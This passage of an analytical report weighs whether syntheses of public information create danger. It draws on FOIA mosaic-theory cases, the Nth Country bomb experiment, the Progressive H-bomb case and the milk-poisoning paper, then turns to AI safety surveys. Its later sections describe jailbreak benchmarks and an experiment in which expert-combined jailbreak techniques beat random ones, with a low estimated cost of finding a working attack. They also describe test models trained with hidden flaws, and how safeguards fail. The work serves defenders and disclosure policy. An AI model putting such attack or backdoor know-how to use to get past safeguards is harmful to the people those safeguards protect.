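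Pozen found that agencies asserted the mosaic theory more aggressively after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their general policy on releasing records also changed. According to Ristroph and Jaffer's *Security's Province in a Democratic Society*, agencies had previously released records unless they could foresee harm, but in October 2001 the attorney general told them to withhold records whenever they had a sound legal basis. Pozen proposed that judges examine mosaic claims more closely.

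The government replies that closer examination would not help because only an insider can see which fragments matter, as Haynsworth had argued in 1972. Burger repeated this in *Sims*, writing that judges, unlike the CIA's director, do not know "the whole picture". He added that an agency might reveal information merely by explaining why it had to withhold a record. The Department of Justice also stresses in its guide to Exemption 1 that courts expect any prediction of harm to be somewhat speculative.

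This reply has some force, because a general who knows how the Army calculates readiness will immediately see what 672 ratings mean, while most newspaper readers will not. But in *Taylor*, the general explained the inference publicly, step by step, without releasing any of the ratings. When an official can describe the kind of conclusion an adversary would draw, outsiders can at least check the reasoning. An official's expertise therefore justifies listening to him more than it justifies excusing him from explaining his reasoning.

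### How closely do judges look?

Insiders also make mistakes, and sometimes nobody notices until an outsider reads the documents. In 1981 the *Washington Post* requested records about the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. *Defense and Deference* (Perlin, 2020) describes the lawsuit that followed, which concerned 2,000 documents totaling 14,000 pages. The court took the rare step of appointing a special master, who reviewed a sample seven years into the case and raised doubts about several of the Department of Defense's refusals to release documents. The Department then reviewed the documents again and released many of them. One was the text of an Associated Press news report, which the Department had not identified as such in its submissions to the court.

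Most requesters get no special master, so judges usually rely on the agency's written declarations. Perlin cites an earlier count of 163 trial court decisions on Exemption 1 in Washington between 1974 and 2012. Requesters won fully or partly in six of them, or 3.7%. This figure alone does not show that the judges were careless, because the agencies may have been right, or may have released the records they had weaker grounds to withhold before anyone sued.

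Perlin doubts that second explanation. She estimates that the National Security Agency backs down on about 0.2% of its Exemption 1 refusals during internal appeals, and the CIA on about 0.7%. But these rates are shares of all refusals, including the many that nobody appealed, so they do not show how often an agency backs down when challenged.

Her main study avoids much of this difficulty by examining the quality of the government's case. She graded the declarations and document indexes that agencies had submitted to courts, then tested whether better submissions were more likely to succeed. If judges were reading them critically, we would expect poor submissions to lose more often. Courts upheld the government's claims 76.2% of the time when the submissions were substandard, and quality had no statistically significant effect on the outcome.

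The study covers Exemption 1 claims in general, so the figure is not a success rate for mosaic arguments. The study could also have missed a small effect of quality, and an agency that argues badly may still be right to keep a document secret. But Perlin objects to the process. FOIA puts the burden of proof on the government, and her results suggest that it often wins without meeting that burden. Judges do not always accept the government's claims. In a 2018 case included in the Department of Justice's guide, a judge accepted that releasing some military records would do harm but rejected the claim for others.

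Perlin proposes that agencies be required to report probabilities when they claim this exemption, which she thinks would make officials consider more carefully what needs to stay secret. It might also answer part of Pozen's complaint. Nobody can refute a statement that a hotel bill could conceivably expose a spy, but if an agency put the chance at 30% for hundreds of similar documents, and some later became public, people could begin to compare its estimates with what happened.

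### Records requests in the age of AI

Agencies now also worry that a requester could combine their records with material the agencies do not hold. Training slides from the Department of Justice describe an official reviewing a log of tracking numbers, each with a geographic abbreviation and a date. Neither the individual numbers nor the log as a whole is classified, but it occurs to the official that someone could combine the log with public information and damage national security. The Department teaches that he may be able to classify the log and withhold it under Exemption 1.

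This goes further than *Taylor*, where all the danger was in the ratings the reporter had requested. It fits the five-step model, in which whoever supplies the last missing step adds the most. But it also means an old, harmless record may become a candidate for secrecy whenever someone else publishes something new.

Melanie Simmons, a statistician at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, has applied the same concern to AI in her graduate thesis, which Seldon summarises in *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks*. She argues that AI systems can combine apparently unrelated facts from many separate releases, and that requesters do not have to state their intentions. Someone could therefore make a series of strategic requests and use the results to reconstruct sensitive information about law enforcement. Simmons wants agencies to use their own AI tools to assess such risks before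 releasing a record.

The trial judge in *Taylor* had raised essentially the same possibility, that people could request information on one unit at a time. The Army answered that it would notice. That may have been true for 168 units and a single headquarters, but it is harder to believe when the requests go to different agencies over several years. Still, Simmons's argument is about what people could do, and Seldon's summary includes no case in which anyone has done it. A graduate thesis by an official is also not government policy.

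The Department of Justice has been slow to update its legal guidance. Blutstein (2025), in *FOIA News*, criticised it for posting a revised chapter on Exemption 1 in January 2025 that mainly covered the law up to 30 November 2022.

Courts have continued to apply the existing exemption. The D.C. Circuit (2025) upheld six agencies' refusal to confirm or deny having certain records, much as *Halkin* had allowed the NSA to stay silent in 1978. In September 2025 another judge granted the government only part of what it asked for in a case over records about the intelligence agencies' purchases of Americans' private data, according to the Department of Justice's *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025).

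### What carries over to a private lab

Suppose the researcher with the survey of AI safeguards works for a company that develops AI systems, and her colleague wants the company to withhold the survey. Some of the government's reasoning would apply. The company may know that one of the published weaknesses still works against its product, although outsiders believe it has been fixed. Readers might then infer something from her choice of entries, just as a foreign service might learn from the CIA's choice of journals. In that case the colleague would have inside knowledge of the danger. If the survey draws only on public papers and reveals nothing about the company, he has no such knowledge to appeal to, and an outside expert could judge the danger about as well as he can.

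Becker's questions would also be useful, and the researcher and the colleague could answer them in an afternoon, without a court. The colleague could say whether he objects to the order of the entries, their number or the links between them. The researcher could check how much of the same material is already available in the same arrangement.

Judges defer to officials partly because the Constitution gives the president and his officials responsibility for national security, and partly because named officials have set out their reasons in affidavits that a court can reject as vague, contradicted or made in bad faith. A company's managers have no such responsibility and don't have to explain their decisions in an affidavit, so this deference does not extend to them.

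FOIA also presumes that the public may see government records, whereas a private company generally has no duty to publish its research. No court reviews the company's decision, no requester has standing to sue, and the company does not have to give reasons. Taylor lost his case, but he knew that the ratings existed, received a written explanation and could present his own evidence, and anyone can still read the judges' opinion and disagree with it. If a company withholds the survey, outsiders may never learn that it exists. Perlin's results suggest that officials can get away with poor reasons even when a judge is supposed to check them. The government's record in court is therefore not a good reason for outsiders to trust a company that gives no reasons at all.

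## What happened when outsiders assembled sensitive accounts from public sources?

Outsiders have sometimes pieced together sensitive accounts from public sources, whereas judges in the records cases had to imagine what an outsider might do. The best-documented cases range from a secret government experiment in the 1960s to a warning that scientists published in 2024.

### The Nth Country experiment

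In spring 1964, Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory in California, assigned two physicists with new doctorates to design an atomic bomb without using any secrets. Analysts worried about the "Nth country", the next state to get the bomb, and Livermore wanted to know how far such a country could get on its own. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified records, has published the project's surviving files.

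David Dobson and David Pipkorn started the work. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use the laboratory's computers and read anything in the open literature, which had grown enormously since 1945, but they had to avoid all classified information. They also knew that a bomb was possible, which the Manhattan Project's scientists had not known at the start. They communicated with their supervisors only in writing, because the managers feared that a raised eyebrow might reveal something.

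The physicists worked out which publications mattered, chose a design and did the calculations, which took about three person-years. They chose a harder design than they needed, partly because they found it more interesting, and said they could have finished a simpler one much sooner. Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, remarked that a government might care more about quick results. Such a government might have needed less time.

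American law treats information on nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if all the sources are public, so nobody had to ask the physicists for restraint. For years, officials would confirm only that the physicists had used unclassified sources and succeeded. The National Security Archive obtained the summary report in the 1990s and later an account of the briefings that followed, but the Department of Energy had cut most of the substance from both.

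The cuts include the bibliography and every discussion of the public sources. Although the books and articles were public, a reader could learn from the list which ones had helped people who succeeded. The list's value comes from the expert judgement used to select them. The bibliography of our researcher's survey would reveal much less, since it lists two hundred papers whether or not they are useful.

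Nobody built the bomb, but James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the project's report, told the physicists that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of Hiroshima. The Atomic Heritage Foundation notes that some experts doubt his assessment. Eby and Germain found that Livermore's calculations did not match the physicists' work, though censorship of the text makes it unclear how much this mattered.

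The experiment comes close to measuring *counterfactual availability*, which is how soon, and with what resources, a reader could get the same content without a given publication. It took three person-years, a fifth of the 15 in the Smyth Report test, though the comparison is rough because the experiment used Livermore's computers. Even so, keeping people from collecting public sources would have done little to protect the basic design from a capable state.

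The physicists' success does not show that anyone with access to a library could have done the same. When asked whether any three physicists would have succeeded, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. A design was also only one step towards a weapon. According to the project's report, the facilities to make the nuclear material would have cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about the less capable attacker whom the researcher's colleague has in mind.

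### United States v. Progressive

Fifteen years later, a freelance writer named Howard Morland wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He and his editors wanted to show that official secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security.

The magazine argued that everything in the article was already in the public domain, and the government agreed that some of it was. Judge Warren, whose opinion appears in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, found that public sources suggested several possible designs but that none correctly described the type the United States used. So besides collecting information, Morland had asked the right questions, made good guesses and separated relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

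Warren thought that knowing which approach is correct could matter a great deal to a weapons programme, because it helps a reader avoid mistakes. He gave the example of French physicists who overlooked an elementary point about chain reactions in the late 1930s, an error that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

The magazine's managing editor sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials asked him not to publish the secret portions and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued in March 1979 to block publication.

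Unlike Marchetti, Morland had signed no secrecy agreement, so the government relied on the Atomic Energy Act. The government claimed the power to censor even public information if, when "drawn together, synthesized and collated", it threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. This is a very strong form of the mosaic principle, because the government was using it to silence a private author who had done the synthesis himself.

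Warren ruled for the government. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. He also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

The judge's main argument was that wrongly allowing the magazine to publish could result in nuclear war, which no court could undo. Wrongly stopping it would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that mistake. This argument deserves some weight, but it is incomplete without an estimate of how much the article would raise the chance of war. Otherwise, a judge could use the same argument to suppress almost any technical writing about nuclear weapons.

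Before issuing the order, Warren offered the parties mediation by two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge. The Federation of American Scientists had urged an out-of-court settlement, but the parties did not accept Warren's offer. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the injunction is one of the few in American history to stop the publication of a story.

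The court order blocking Morland's H-bomb article lasted about six months. In September, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing similar material, and the government dropped its case the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

Nobody has shown that any country used the article, but the lawsuit probably made it more useful to foreign weapons designers. Without the lawsuit, they would have had to guess whether a freelance writer had got the physics right. Warren's published findings described the article as more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than anything in the public literature. Haynsworth had worried about former officials confirming rumours, but in this case the government and a federal court confirmed the article's accuracy.

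### Sean Gorman's map

Sean Gorman, a graduate student at George Mason University, mapped the business and industrial sectors of the American economy and the fibre-optic cables that connect them. According to Fox News' *Student Demonstrates That Some Information Is Too Much*, he got all of his information from public websites.

Gorman put the layers together and identified where the system might break down. This is close to what Quist called an association, since a cable route and a bank's address may each be harmless while the fact that the bank depends on that cable is not. Gorman had come to the university to study infrastructure and economic growth a month before the attacks of 11 September 2001. After the attacks, people read the same kind of map very differently.

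By the summer of 2003, companies wanted to seize Gorman's dissertation and government officials wanted to suppress it (Blumenfeld, 2003, *Dissertation Could Be Security Threat*). His own professor had called it "tedious and unimportant". Some security experts told journalists that it should be burned or classified. The compilation clause that President Bush had signed that March probably did not apply to it, since Gorman was a private author.

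Gorman instead reached an understanding with the Department of Homeland Security. According to Rappaport's *On the Map*, he assured the department that he could publish the dissertation and put the more sensitive information in a separate report. He received his doctorate in 2004. By then, a sponsored project was extending his work, and George Mason University (2003) had presented the project as an example of cooperation with government and industry. In 2006, Gorman and two of his professors founded a mapping company, and the Department of Homeland Security became one of its main clients.

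Nobody appears to have traced an attack to the dissertation. The fact that the department became a customer is better evidence of the map's value to defenders, since a network's owners cannot strengthen its weak points until someone finds them. It does not show that Gorman should have published everything. The public version left out the most sensitive material, so we cannot infer from the apparent lack of attacks what would have happened after full release.

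### The RAND study of government maps

Gorman's map also raised the broader question of how much attackers gain from the maps and location data that governments publish. For *Mapping the Risks* (2004), Baker, Lachman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND examined 629 federal geospatial datasets. They judged that fewer than 6%, or at most 37, could be useful to an attacker, and that none was critical to an attack. Fewer than 1%, or at most six, were both useful and unavailable elsewhere.

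If the government had withdrawn all 629 datasets, the public would have lost access to them, but by these estimates at least 592 of the withdrawals would not have improved security. Most of the others would only have sent the attacker to another source.

The percentages are based on counts of individual datasets, so they cannot rule out a dangerous combination. A map that is useless to an attacker on its own may become useful when someone lays it over another. The study's question about other sources is still the right one to ask about a combination because, by Quist's key-item argument, withholding a piece protects the whole only if nobody can replace it.

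### The milk paper

In 2005, Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University wrote a paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on how terrorists might poison the American milk supply. Wein had previously modelled attacks with anthrax and smallpox.

Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, considered the underlying information public. Wein and Liu combined it in a mathematical model. They estimated that an attack could reach hundreds of thousands of people, identified weak points in the milk supply chain and compared ways to protect it. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) reported a suggested cost of one cent per half-gallon of milk to eliminate the threat.

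According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Shows How Terrorists Could Use Milk to Kill*, Wein had briefed senior officials and dairy representatives the previous autumn. When the officials did not follow up, he assumed they had no serious objection. He then described the scenario in a newspaper essay in May 2005. The Department of Health and Human Services asked the Academy to stop the paper only when it was about to appear. An assistant secretary, Stewart Simonson, called the paper a "road map for terrorists" in a letter that Progressive Grocer's *Despite NAS Concerns, Nation's Got Safe Milk, Says Industry* quotes.

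McCook reports in *PNAS publishes bioterror paper, after all* that the journal waited four weeks and then published the paper on 28 June "as originally accepted". The department still objected but could not stop publication because the data were unclassified. Its spokesman complained that the department, rather than the Academy, would have to deal with the consequences.

Alberts (2005), in *Modeling attacks on the food supply*, defended the decision to publish. He argued that the paper gave terrorists no important information that they could not immediately find on the web, and that publication would help protect the public, because state governments and consumers who knew of the danger could press for full adoption of safer processing.

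His first argument does not fully answer Simonson, who was objecting to the synthesis, which can be useful even if every fact in it is public. The second argument is better because it concerns the benefits of the synthesis. A list of public facts about dairies would not have shown a state official which protective measure to buy first.

A few years earlier, the National Academies had kept an appendix out of a public report on agricultural bioterrorism. CIDRAP's *Experts call for national plan to cope with agricultural bioterrorism* describes the appendix as detailed accounts of specific pathogens that terrorists might use. Two government bodies had reviewed the report, but the Academies made the decision themselves. One plausible reason they published the milk paper but not the appendix is that the paper was organised around what defenders could do, while the appendix was organised around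 the pathogens.

Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association gave the industry's objections in the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*. He pointed out that the industry had been working on this threat with regulators since 2002, so defenders had less to learn from the paper than readers might think. He also thought the claim that terrorists already knew everything ignored copycats, who might never have thought of the idea until they saw it in the news. That risk is an attention hazard, and more than 500 newspapers carried the story.

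Detlefsen also disputed Wein's model, which relied on research into other foods. He said that two studies of milk itself suggested a much smaller danger, but conceded that neither was publicly available. The security scholar Milton Leitenberg separately challenged several of Wein's assumptions, including how easily terrorists could get what they needed.

If Detlefsen was right about the studies, secrecy helped produce the alarming estimate he complained about. Wein could not correct his model with research he was not allowed to see, and publication at least let people with better information dispute the estimate. The same could happen with the researcher's survey if a company has fixed a weakness without telling anyone.

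There has been no known attack of the kind Wein and Liu described. Dairies tightened their security by putting new seals on tankers, restricting access to plants and changing pasteurisation. But much of this work had started before the paper came out, so not all of it can be credited to the paper. Wein accepted that changes since 2001 might mean his estimates were too high.

### Bird flu and mirror life

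The 2011–2012 dispute over H5N1 bird flu, though more famous than any of these cases, concerned new results. Two teams had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board first asked them to omit key details from their papers, then supported publishing revised versions in March 2012. Withholding those details could have kept them from readers for a while because they were not yet available elsewhere, whereas Wein's critics wanted to withhold an analysis of material that was largely in libraries and on the web.

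Scientists faced a different choice with mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Known organisms consistently build their proteins and DNA from one form of each building block, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. No one has made one, but some researchers had hoped to.

Adamala and colleagues (2024) warned in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science*, that a mirror bacterium might escape many of the defences that protect people, animals and plants from infection. The underlying research on mirror molecules, immunity and ecology was already public, but it belonged to separate fields. By connecting it, the 38 authors revealed the kind of additional relationship that American classification officials look for in a compilation.

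In this case, the authors themselves asked other scientists not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to support such work, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. They published their reasoning in the article and in a technical report of about 300 pages.

The case for publishing was unusually good. The authors thought that mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away and would require a large investment, so a malicious reader could do little with the warning in the near future. The people most likely to create the danger were well-meaning scientists, and several authors had once hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Scientists may well give up a promising line of research if they can check the argument against it, but they probably won't if a stranger just tells them that the reasons are secret.

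The publication has already led to scientific meetings on preventing the risk. It is too early to say whether the restraint will last, or whether the warning has interested anyone who wants to cause harm.

Some surveys of AI safeguards could resemble the mirror life warning. If four weaknesses share a cause in how developers train their systems, developers may keep repeating the mistake until someone shows them the connection. The resemblance is weaker if an attacker could use the weaknesses immediately, because the mirror life warning was relatively safe only because misuse was a decade away.

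### The cases compared

| Case | Already public | What the author added | Who asked for restraint | What came out | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nth Country, 1964–67 | Scientific literature since 1945 | Selection of sources and a bomb design | Nobody; the law made the design secret | Censored reports, decades later | Probably a workable design, which nobody built |
| *The Progressive*, 1979 | Scattered accounts of possible designs | The choice of a correct account | Department of Energy | The article, after about six months | No proven use; the lawsuit confirmed its accuracy |
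| Gorman, 2003 | Data on public websites | Links between industries and cables | Companies and federal officials | The dissertation, with sensitive material kept separate | No known attack; Homeland Security became a client |
| Wein and Liu, 2005 | Most of the facts about milk and the threat | A model of harm and countermeasures | Department of Health and Human Services | The paper as accepted, after four weeks | No known attack; security improved, partly for other reasons |
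| Mirror life, 2024 | Research in several separate fields | The connection between them | The authors, addressing other scientists | An article and a long technical report | Scientific meetings; otherwise too early to tell |

In three of the five cases, someone tried to stop a private author from publishing a synthesis, and in all three most or all of the work came out within about a year. But these cases reached the newspapers or the courts. An author who quietly agrees not to publish leaves nothing to study, so the table probably makes restraint look less successful than it is.

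### Why an absence of known harm proves little

Disasters of this kind are rare whether or not anyone publishes, so the fact that none followed doesn't show that the officials were wrong.

Suppose the chance of a major attack on the milk supply over twenty years was 1% without the paper and 2% with it. The chance of no attack would then be 99% without the paper and 98% with it, so the absence of an attack is very weak evidence about whether the paper was dangerous. If such an attack would kill 100,000 people, though, the extra percentage point of risk amounts to 1,000 expected deaths.

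There are also too few cases to draw conclusions from. Four of the works in the table reached the public in some form. Even if each had a 50% chance of leading to harm, all four would turn out harmless one time in sixteen.

Publication may also cause harm that nobody traces back to it. Warren feared that Morland's article would help a country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. Five countries had one in 1979, and India and North Korea have since claimed to have tested one. A country that had learned something from the article would have no reason to announce it, and nobody can observe when its weapons programme would have succeeded otherwise.

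Very probably, nothing terrible would have happened if Gorman had published his most sensitive material, so the lack of a disaster after he set it aside doesn't prove that secrecy works. An author makes the same mistake if she treats quiet years after publication as proof that publishing was safe. The benefits of publication are also hard to see in quiet years. If a company reroutes a cable because of Gorman's map and an attack then fails, or never takes place, nobody will know that the map helped.

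The Nth Country experiment is more informative than the other cases because Livermore gave capable people a task and looked at what they could produce, rather than waiting for a disaster. But it tested only what they could do with the raw literature. To learn what a synthesis adds, Livermore would have needed to start a second group of equally good physicists with a well-organised survey of the same publications and compare how long each group took.

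## What does a synthesis of AI safety findings add to its parts?

A survey might have saved the second group of physicists only a few days if its author had just gathered the publications, or a year if the author had also tested them and thrown out the bad ones. In AI safety, the kind of finding gathered also matters, because different kinds help different people.

### Kinds of dual-use finding

Our researcher's survey covers weaknesses of safeguards. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) measured such weaknesses in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, produced for the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons. They sent harmful requests to eight AI models, first plainly worded and then reworked with known *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get past safeguards. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Developers can use such results to repair their systems, and customers can use them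 to choose between systems. The results may also interest someone looking for a way around a system's refusal.

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure what a system could do if its safeguards failed, such as how much it could help someone plan a cyberattack. Developers use the results to decide how strong the safeguards need to be, and governments use them to decide what to regulate. An attacker could use them to pick a system worth breaking. He might also learn from them that a task is now feasible, much as the Livermore physicists knew from the start that a bomb could work.

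Researchers also build test models with deliberate flaws. For example, they might train a model to misbehave only in certain situations, then check whether an auditor who knows nothing about the flaw can find it. This helps people design audits, because they rarely know which flaws a real system has. But the same training method could help someone plant a hidden flaw in a model that other people will rely on.

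Other findings are about gaps in evaluation. The automated judge in the MLCommons benchmark passed 16.4% of hazardous answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as hazardous. Anyone who relies on the scores needs to know these error rates. A developer who wants a better score without making a safer product is the person most likely to misuse such a finding, so MLCommons keeps the judge's exact configuration private.

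Finally, some safety training methods also raise capability. A method that makes a model follow complicated instructions more faithfully helps ordinary users as well as a developer enforcing safety rules. It may also help a competitor who wants a more capable model and has no interest in the rules. A single paper on such a method usually contains both the benefit and the risk, so a survey adds less.

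The mosaic argument is stronger when a survey combines different kinds of findings. If one paper measures which systems are most capable at a dangerous task, and another measures which are easiest to break, a reader of both can work out which system is both capable at the task and easy to break. That combination is an association in Quist's sense, since neither paper reveals it alone.

### Five things a synthesis can add

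Whatever findings it covers, a synthesis can do up to five things for its readers:

1. Find results that are scattered across papers, code repositories and forums.
2. Filter out those that do not work.
3. Rank what is left, for example by severity.
4. Order it into a procedure that a reader can follow.
5. Show which gaps nobody defends.

An author who only finds results has written a compilation, while the other four additions take expert judgement.

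Finding the papers mostly helps defenders, because they need a complete list and an attacker usually doesn't. Suppose that each of the researcher's two hundred papers describes one weakness, that ten of the weaknesses still work against a certain product, and that reading a paper and testing its weakness takes half a day. An attacker who goes through the papers in random order will find a working weakness after about 18 papers on average, or nine working days. The product's developer has to fix all ten, and because its engineers don't know there are only ten, they have to go through all two hundred papers, which takes 100 days. An attacker can do without any one of the ten relevant papers, but if the engineers miss one because it appeared in an obscure place, the product stays open to attack.

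An attacker may also need little help finding the parts. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI (2026) reports that some successful attacks on leading AI models used building blocks that a person could find in about fifteen minutes with a simple web search.

This argument assumes that an attacker needs only one of the weaknesses. If the papers instead describe necessary steps in a single attack, as in the five-step model, gathering them could help the attacker more.

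### Filtering and ranking

Readers of AI safety papers often cannot tell which results are reliable. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), a pilot study, examined ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Ten is a very small sample, and the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. But MLCommons also could not always reproduce the success rates reported for published jailbreaks. Some researchers had counted any answer that was not a refusal as a success, and some had tested older models that were easier to break.

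An author who tests published weaknesses and discards the failures therefore adds information that the papers lack. If the researcher's survey identified the ten weaknesses that still work, it would save the developer about 95 days and the attacker about nine. That difference favours publication, but days saved don't measure harm. Saving the attacker nine days might matter more than saving the developer 95 if the attacker would otherwise have given up after three.

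FAR.AI has run an experiment much like the one Livermore would have needed. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques for getting past safeguards, most of them from public sources, for *AI Security Leaderboard*. A computer combined these techniques at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to help their defenders, built another 500 from the same set. The team tried the attacks on four leading models. An attack counted as successful if it got harmful help with more than three quarters of the test requests in at least one of five fields, such as biology or hacking.

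On the weakest model, 6.3% of the random attacks succeeded (63 of 1,000), compared with 77% of the expert's (385 of 500). On the next weakest, the rates were 1.8% (18 of 1,000) and 46.2% (231 of 500). Expert selection therefore raised the success rate about twelvefold on the first model and twenty-sixfold on the second, although both sets of attacks used the same parts.

The expert mostly left out techniques that rarely help and used the effective ones repeatedly. Timm and colleagues also found that the expert's attacks did best on the models and fields where random attacks already did fairly well. They concluded that expertise had improved attacks on known weak points but had not uncovered different ones. This is good evidence that expert judgement can provide a lot of uplift without adding new facts, as Quist's warhead estimate suggested.

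The experiment is limited evidence about surveys. It involved one expert, and a reader could not gain that expert's years of practice from thirty pages. None of the 1,500 attacks succeeded against the other two models. Expert selection helps an attacker much less when a developer has already defended against the whole class of attack, at least until the attacker turns to more resource-intensive methods, which the team did not test.

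A ranking creates an attention hazard, but it also shows a developer with time for only three repairs where to start. Once those repairs are made, the top of the attacker's list is out of date, and this can happen quickly. The expert found ten successful attacks in biology on one company's older model and none on its successor, though the newer model did no better in the other four fields.

### Procedures and undefended gaps

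Attackers and defenders want much the same information from filtering and ranking, but a public procedure helps attackers more. Developers need to understand how a safeguard fails in order to repair it, and they can usually do so without step-by-step instructions that strangers could follow. Maple and colleagues therefore recommend telling developers about the general mechanism of a failure and keeping the exact attacks protected. Navaie makes a similar distinction between evidence for a claim and the capability behind it. He notes that drug companies publish trial data without publishing how to make the drug.

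Some defenders need the full procedure, for example to check that a fix works, but an author can send it to them privately. Publishing it mostly adds readers who could not have assembled it themselves. Some will be students or hobbyists, but those who intend harm gain the most, because the procedure replaces expertise they lack.

The FAR.AI experiment shows how much expertise an automated procedure can replace. The team built a toolkit that assembled attacks automatically, and about one random attack in sixteen succeeded on the weakest model. They estimated that an attacker with the toolkit could find a successful attack for about $58. The attacker would hardly need an expert's advice, because he could keep trying random attacks until one worked.

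*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) studies how people manipulate what AI search tools cite. The paper acknowledges that its measurements could help manipulators choose targets, but it publishes them anyway, while withholding content-generation templates and other tools that would make manipulation easier. It argues that manipulators can already buy the know-how, so the measurements help defenders more. This is plausible, though the authors were judging their own work and did not estimate how much either side would gain.

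A synthesis that shows which gaps nobody defends carries a different risk. Like the absence of a silo number 501, such a gap is seldom visible in any single paper, and an author can identify it only after reading most of the literature. An attacker who learns of it can act at once, while defenders may first have to invent a defence. In FAR.AI's tests, by contrast, other developers already had defences in use against every class of weakness found, so the companies concerned could start work immediately.

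Authors should still point out some undefended gaps, because funders and researchers need to know where work is missing. The mirror life scientists, for example, did a service by describing a distant danger for which nobody was prepared. Pointing out a gap is riskiest when people can exploit it today and nobody is close to a defence.

### The MLCommons test

MLCommons has proposed a test that could settle part of the dispute between the researcher and her colleague. Before a release, Maple and colleagues would have the publisher ask whether it only documents a weakness or also makes that weakness materially easier to exploit, by saving an attacker effort, expertise or resources. They list several factors that should influence the decision, four of which apply directly to the weakness itself:

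- *Severity* is how bad the resulting harm could be.
- *Transferability* is whether an attack that works on one system also works on others.
- *Scalability* is whether an attacker can repeat it cheaply many times.
- *Patchability* is whether somebody can repair the weakness.

An author should check these factors rather than assume them. For example, known jailbreaks do not always transfer. Three of the eight models in the MLCommons benchmark gave fewer unsafe answers to requests reworked as jailbreaks than to the plain versions. The team could not tell whether these models had recognised the attacks or failed to understand them.

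MLCommons also considered whether attackers are held back by a lack of information rather than a lack of materials. If a would-be attacker understands the method but cannot get the equipment, another explanation of the method helps him little. The Nth Country physicists, for example, had a design but no way to make the nuclear material.

The MLCommons test improves on the colleague's complaint because it requires him to say what a reader could do more easily with the survey than with the two hundred papers. It also shows why a common defence is weak. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), a legal paper on the privacy harms that arise when AI systems combine information, defends its descriptions of data extraction techniques on the grounds that they give no more detail than the works it cites. That is probably enough for a legal paper. But a survey that repeats only published details could still fail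 the test, since the FAR.AI expert multiplied the success rate through selection alone.

The test has two problems. MLCommons does not say how large a reduction in effort is material, or how to weigh a severe weakness that a company can fix in a week against a milder one that nobody can fix. Quist found the same fault in the rule about "substantially complete" lists. A publisher who applies the test to one release at a time could also repeat the cautious reviewer's mistake from the five-step model, unless they count their own earlier releases as already public.

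### Weaknesses that nobody can recall

How easily a published weakness can be fixed depends heavily on who runs the model. The company that runs a *hosted* model keeps it on its own computers and lets users send requests over the internet. It can respond to a weakness by retraining the model, filtering requests and answers, or closing a user's account. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download and run it. The developer can release a safer version, but it cannot repair or recall the copies people already have.

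If a company repairs its hosted model within 30 days of a publication, and people keep using an open-weight model with the same weakness for two years, the weakness stays open about 24 times as long in the open-weight model. Publication also protects people less for an open-weight model, because a warning can't lead to a repair of the existing copies. It can still help the developer with its next model and help customers decide whether to use the current one. A business that offers the open-weight model as an online service can add filters, but an attacker can avoid them by running his own copy.

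Research on open-weight models does not always call for more secrecy, because someone who has the weights can interfere directly with how the model runs and may not need a clever prompt at all. Timm and colleagues used an open-weight model with broken safeguards to help write their harmful test requests. A survey of prompt-based weaknesses provides little uplift to an attacker with an easier way in, even if those weaknesses are permanent. The danger comes from a severe, permanent weakness that gives him something he could not get more easily by tampering with the model.

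Repairs to hosted models can also be less thorough than they look. Timm's team adapted published prompts instead of copying them, because they expected providers to have blocked the exact wording of widely shared attacks. The underlying mechanism carried over to the new prompts. A survey that explains mechanisms in general terms may therefore stay useful to attackers for longer than a list of exact prompts, even though the list looks more dangerous. The mechanism is also what developers most need to understand. Two models withstood every attack in the experiment, which shows that developers can defend against whole classes of attacks.

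### A survey, a leaderboard and a guide

The five additions do not all appear in every kind of document:

| Addition | Academic survey | Leaderboard of model weaknesses | Step-by-step guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Yes | Yes, before testing | Only what the procedure needs |
| Filtering | Sometimes | Yes, by testing | Yes, if the author tried it |
| Ranking | Often, by severity | Yes, usually by model | Seldom |
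| Ordering into a procedure | Seldom | No | Yes |
| Showing undefended gaps | Often, under "open problems" | Sometimes | Sometimes, by implication |

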